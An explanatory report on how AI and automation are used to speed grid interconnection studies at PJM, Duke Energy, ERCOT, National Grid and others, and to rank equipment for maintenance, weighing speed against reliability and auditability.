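### How engineers study a connection

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides the process of connecting a power plant to the grid into four stages: the request, the studies, a signed agreement and commercial operation. For the studies, engineers add the plant to a computer model of the future grid and calculate the power flowing on every line. They repeat the calculation with each component out of service in turn, as the N-1 rule requires, and for different conditions, such as a summer peak and a mild night. Other studies check whether circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit and whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance.

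If a line would overload, its owner designs an upgrade, and the projects that cause the overload share the cost. Suppose a line has a limit of 500 MW and would carry 400 MW after the worst single failure. Project A would add 80 MW to it and project B would add 30 MW. Either project fits alone, but together they bring the line to 510 MW and require a $22 million upgrade. If they share the cost in proportion to the power they add, A pays $16 million and B pays $6 million. If B then withdraws, A no longer needs the upgrade, so the engineers have to redo the study.

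Grid operators often have to rerun a study because projects drop out. *Cycle Schedule Update* (Lambert, 2026) describes a group of projects at PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM finished the last phase of the group's study in September 2025 with 130 projects. It reran the study in December with the 87 that remained, and had to plan another rerun when only 74 signed their agreements.

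PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that the three study phases for the same group of projects took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or about 15 months in total. AI could shorten this by checking applications, approximating the simulations, or finding connection points that need no upgrade. NERC's mandatory standards require a study of how a new plant or large customer would affect reliability, whatever software the engineers use.

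### PJM and Duke Energy

PJM uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, to review applications. According to PJM (2026), the tool finds sections of documents that need further review and helps assess them. *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress* (Bielak, 2025) lists checks that PJM planned to automate with AI, such as whether a developer controls enough land and whether the engineering drawings match the application.

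These checks don't determine how much spare capacity the grid keeps. A tool that missed a mistake in an application could let bad data into the simulations, but engineers at PJM and the companies that own the lines review the simulation results. PJM then files the agreements with the federal regulator, FERC.

PJM expects HyperQ to reduce study times and is evaluating it on 715 projects, totaling 201.5 GW, that PJM accepted in August 2026. According to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026), developers must now put up money and prove that they control a site before the study begins, which should mean fewer withdrawals and reruns. If the studies finish sooner, it will be hard to tell how much HyperQ helped, because the new entry rules may have helped more.

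PJM's earlier gains came mainly from ordinary automation and hiring. Bielak reports that automation and a doubling of staff together cut processing time by 60 percent. If doubling the staff alone would have halved the time, automation reduced total staff hours by only about a fifth, because twice as many people worked 40 percent as long. The savings were much larger for some tasks.

| Task | Before automation | After automation | Hours saved on the first large group |
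|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing upgrade costs | 1–4 hours per report | Seconds | 1,500 |
| Producing reports | 2–4 hours per report | 30 minutes per report | 1,500 |
| Validating upgrades | 1–2 days per report | 3–6 days per group | 1,000 |
| Building grid models | 2–4 months | 2–4 weeks | 700 |

Bielak also says quality improved. Dividing costs by hand was prone to error, and reports on different projects could propose conflicting upgrades until PJM linked the data. These improvements are plausible, but while he gives the number of hours saved, he gives no error counts.

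Duke Energy, a large utility based in North Carolina, has worked with AWS on planning software since at least 2022. Amazon's *Duke Energy Collaborates with AWS to Develop Smart Grid Solutions* (2022) describes planning studies that require hundreds of millions of power-flow calculations. Duke aimed to finish these in 15 minutes instead of the weeks they would take on traditional computers. The software estimates how much more demand the local grid can take without harming reliability or power quality, and recommends cost-effective solutions. It therefore optimizes for cost and treats reliability as a constraint.

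More recently, AWS advertised a conference session on how Duke uses AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to connect power plants and large customers to the grid faster. Duke still has to meet NERC's standards for its own lines.

Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke are having success with AI in parts of the connection process. But Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, reports that in June 2026 the trade group Advanced Energy United found no evidence yet that US grid operators were processing requests more quickly. Both can be true, since a faster document check saves little time overall if the study then waits for a developer to decide whether to withdraw.

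Software can also repeat an entire study. Utility Dive reports that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, took two years to study a large group of projects by hand. A program from the company Pearl Street reproduced the study in 10 days with largely similar results. The remaining differences matter because the program could include an unneeded upgrade, which wastes money, or miss a needed one, which could leave a line overloaded and make the grid less reliable. The program may have benefited from data that people had already spent months correcting.

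### ERCOT and MIT

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, designed its process for large loads when it had 40 to 50 projects to consider. In 2025 it received 225 new requests. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* explains that by the time one data center finishes its studies, other projects have joined the queue and made the results out of date. In June 2026, Texas approved a process that will start with a batch of projects called "Batch Zero".

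*Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. A roadmap from ERCOT (2025) includes machine learning for optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to run power plants without overloading any lines. ERCOT lists this project under reliability, not cost or speed, which shows what ERCOT intends but isn't a measured result.

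Researchers usually train such a model on thousands of cases that a conventional solver has already worked out. The model then estimates the answer to a new case almost instantly. Suppose planners use it to screen 100,000 cases, 100 of which contain an overload. It catches 99 of these and flags 1,000 safe cases. The planners run a full simulation of the 1,099 flagged cases and clear the false alarms, but they never simulate the case with the overload it missed. The only errors left are therefore missed overloads, which make it easier to approve a connection.

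This resembles what happens when a language model drops a constraint from a formula. If engineers run the full simulation on the final plan for every case the rules require, they will catch any overload the model missed, and its mistake will only cause a delay. So the tool's safety depends largely on whether it helps engineers find a plan or replaces the final test of that plan.

### Finding spare capacity

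In March 2026, National Grid, which supplies electricity in upstate New York, announced a project with the startup GridCARE to find unused grid capacity for large customers. GridCARE says getting power to a data center often takes three to seven years, and that its software could reduce this to as little as 6 to 12 months. The software searches a vast number of operating scenarios for the few hours when the grid would lack enough capacity, then proposes ways to get through those hours, such as batteries.

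The companies promise to protect reliability and customers' rates, but they don't say in their announcement who will check the software's results. National Grid owns the lines, so it has to ensure that any connection meets the reliability standards. Utility Dive notes that the companies named no customers, so the announcement is evidence only of what they hope to achieve. An earlier GridCARE project with the Oregon utility Portland General Electric had a more specific goal of freeing 80 MW for data centers in 2026.

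GridCARE cites a Stanford estimate that the grid normally uses about a third of its capacity. Much of the rest is kept free in case equipment fails. In the earlier example of the two towns, both main lines had to run at half capacity on a normal day to pass the N-1 test.

Even so, a utility can sometimes use this capacity safely. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW. After the worst single failure, it would have to carry 70 MW in most hours but 95 MW in the 20 busiest hours of the year. A data center that always needs 30 MW can't connect without an upgrade. If it can cut its demand by 25 MW in those 20 hours, it can connect right away, giving up only about 0.2 percent of its annual energy use.

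The new plan passes N-1 in every hour, but it uses up a margin that the rule didn't require. Suppose a second failure pushes another 20 MW onto the line on an ordinary day. The line would have carried 90 MW before the data center arrived, but now it would have to carry 120 MW. If the utility can order the data center to cut demand in any emergency, the grid is about as safe as before. But if the contract covers only the 20 hours that the software predicted, the grid is less resilient even though it still meets N-1.

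The US Energy Department has a similar project under its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the program funds AI for running the grid, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab, Amazon Web Services Partner to Connect AI Data Centers* describes GridSearch, which screens thousands of possible locations to find where a new connection would affect the grid least.

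GridSearch aims to find locations where a new connection would have minimal impact on the grid. A good location could save a developer from both a long wait and an expensive upgrade, though the developer still needs a formal study before connecting. But the locations with the least impact are usually those with the most slack. If many developers use the tool, they could fill the best-protected parts of the grid first, so planners would need to repeat the search after each connection and decide how much slack to leave.

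### Does faster mean less resilient?

The public measures clearly lean toward speed.

| Project | Main measures or goals made public | What limits or checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's HyperQ and automation | Study time, staff hours, size of the backlog | Engineers' review, NERC standards, filing with FERC |
| Duke Energy and AWS | Computing time, cost of solutions | Limits on power quality and reliability |
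| ERCOT and MIT | Better connection planning | ERCOT's own studies, NERC standards |
| National Grid and GridCARE | Time to power, use of existing lines, cost | National Grid's duty to meet the standards |
| GridSearch | Locations screened, impact on the grid | Formal study before connection |

Reliability appears mostly in the last column, as something the tools must not harm. A partial exception is *Utilities can use AI to solve grid backlogs*, in which Santamaria (2026) claims that utilities using AI for planning are getting fewer outages as well as faster approvals and lower costs. But he leads the energy business at AWS, which sells such tools.

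A floor can protect a value even when nobody reports progress on it, as it did for maintenance in the example of the crew with 60 hours. In November 2026, PJM proposed cutting interconnection studies from two years to one. *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) also describes a separate proposal for a similar floor, which would require data centers to stay connected through certain disturbances. If many switched to backup generators at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilize the grid.

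The effect of faster connection on the grid also depends on what is being connected. Suppose a region has a peak demand of 100 GW and 115 GW of power plants, so its reserve is 15 percent of demand. Connecting another 10 GW of plants raises the reserve to 25 percent, while connecting 10 GW of data centers lowers it to 4.5 percent. PJM's 715 projects are all power plants or storage, and PJM says that demand is growing faster than supply and putting reliability at risk. A shorter study of these projects could therefore make the grid more resilient. Connecting GridCARE's customers faster is more likely to make it less resilient, unless they bring their own power or can reduce their demand.

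Planners can also use faster software to test more failures. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs. At one second per simulation, the single failures take 17 minutes and the pairs take almost six days. With software a thousand times faster, the pairs take about eight minutes. A utility could use the time it saves to check the pairs, or check only the single failures and issue the approval sooner. The reported study time wouldn't show which it chose.

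Shorter studies may not increase throughput much. PJM has 51 GW of projects with signed agreements, but many are stalled by permits or equipment shortages, or aren't being built at all. In Texas, 321 GW of the large loads in the April queue had not submitted studies to ERCOT. PJM says it is working on study speed because its planners can influence it. This is reasonable, but the measure then reflects what PJM controls as well as what its customers need.

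### Choosing what to maintain

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities also use AI to rank equipment for maintenance. This practice is older than the current boom in data centers, and it is evidence that AI planning tools do not serve only throughput.

*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes models that researchers built with the utility Con Edison to help it decide what to repair first. The models ranked power cables, joints, transformers and manholes by their risk of failure. Manholes matter because damaged cables inside them can cause fires and explosions.

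*Big Data* (2013), by Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, recounts a test in the Bronx. Researchers ranked manholes by risk, using data up to the middle of 2008. The top tenth of the list contained 44 percent of the manholes that had serious incidents in 2009. The best predictors were the age of the cables and whether a manhole had had trouble before.

The test shows that the ranking could predict incidents, but not how many incidents the repairs prevented. A utility that inspected only the top tenth of the ranking would also have missed more than half of the manholes that had serious incidents.

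Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) worked with the city of Syracuse, New York, and had similar success predicting which water pipes would break within three years (*Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*). They compared their model with simpler rules by looking at the one percent of pipes that each ranked as riskiest.

| Method of ranking | Share of the top one percent that broke |
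|---|---|
| Chance | 8% |
| Age of the pipe | 10% |
| Past breaks | 48% |
| Machine learning | 62% |

Pipe age is easy to measure but was almost useless for predicting breaks here. A city that replaced its oldest pipes first would have spent much of its budget on sound ones. The number of past breaks was a far better predictor, and the model improved on that by a smaller but worthwhile amount. In a later trial, the 52 pipes that the model ranked as riskiest had 33 breaks in two years. This confirmed the forecast, but the city hadn't prevented those breaks.

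A better ranking can lead a utility to do more maintenance or less. Suppose a utility has 10,000 manholes, 100 of which will have a serious incident next year, and an inspection costs $1,000 and saves $50,000 if it finds one of those 100. A random inspection is worth $500 on average, so a solver that minimizes cost will schedule none. With a ranking as good as the one in the Bronx, an inspection in the top tenth is worth $2,200 on average, so the solver will schedule inspections for all 1,000 manholes in that group.

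Now suppose the utility already inspects 4,400 manholes a year at random, because the regulator expects it to find 44 of the 100. With the ranking, it can find the same number with 1,000 inspections. If it keeps doing 4,400, it will find many more, but if it is judged on cost, it will probably cut the other 3,400. The same ranking can therefore support more upkeep or less, depending on the utility's objective.

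Maintenance can also distort the predictions of a model trained on failures. If crews repair the riskiest cables every spring, those cables will rarely fail, and a model trained on the next year's data may rate them as low-risk. New York's fire department had the same problem when extra companies shortened response times and made an area look overprotected. The utility can avoid much of this error by including past repairs in the data, if crews record them accurately.

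Companies also often promote maintenance tools for their speed. AWS's conference program includes a talk on how the Australian utility Endeavour Energy used drones and AI to "slash" inspection times. Faster inspections could let the same crews examine more lines, or let the utility employ fewer crews. It is therefore hard to tell from a headline about speed whether a tool supports throughput or upkeep.

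### Checking the tools and working without them

To learn whether a tool favors one kind of work, someone has to examine its past decisions. Wilden cites an expert who says that most utilities could not trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey finding, but the problem would be serious wherever it occurs. Wilden also reports that uneven results and results that nobody can audit are limiting wider use.

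Suppose an AI tool recommends delaying a transformer's service, and the transformer fails two years later. Investigators would need the inspection reports the tool used, the model version, the ranking it produced and any changes a person made. Without these records, they couldn't tell whether the tool missed a warning, whether the warning was absent from its data, or whether a manager overruled it. The first is roughly a fault in the planner, the second a fault in the specification and the third a decision by the institution, so the utility wouldn't know which to fix.

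Con Edison's models were easier to check because Rudin and colleagues chose factors that engineers could understand and kept the data processing transparent. An engineer who knows that a manhole ranks high because of its old cables and past trouble can compare those reasons with what the crew finds there.

A utility may also come to depend on a tool that its staff can no longer replace or repair. Bielak expected PJM's automation to save 8,300 hours on the second large group of projects, about four years of work for one person. If PJM keeps people who can do that work by hand and they stay in practice, they can take over when the software fails or gives strange results. Otherwise, the next group of projects could wait while PJM trains replacements. So far PJM has added staff along with automation, but a planner judged only on study time and cost would have little reason to keep people with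 those skills.
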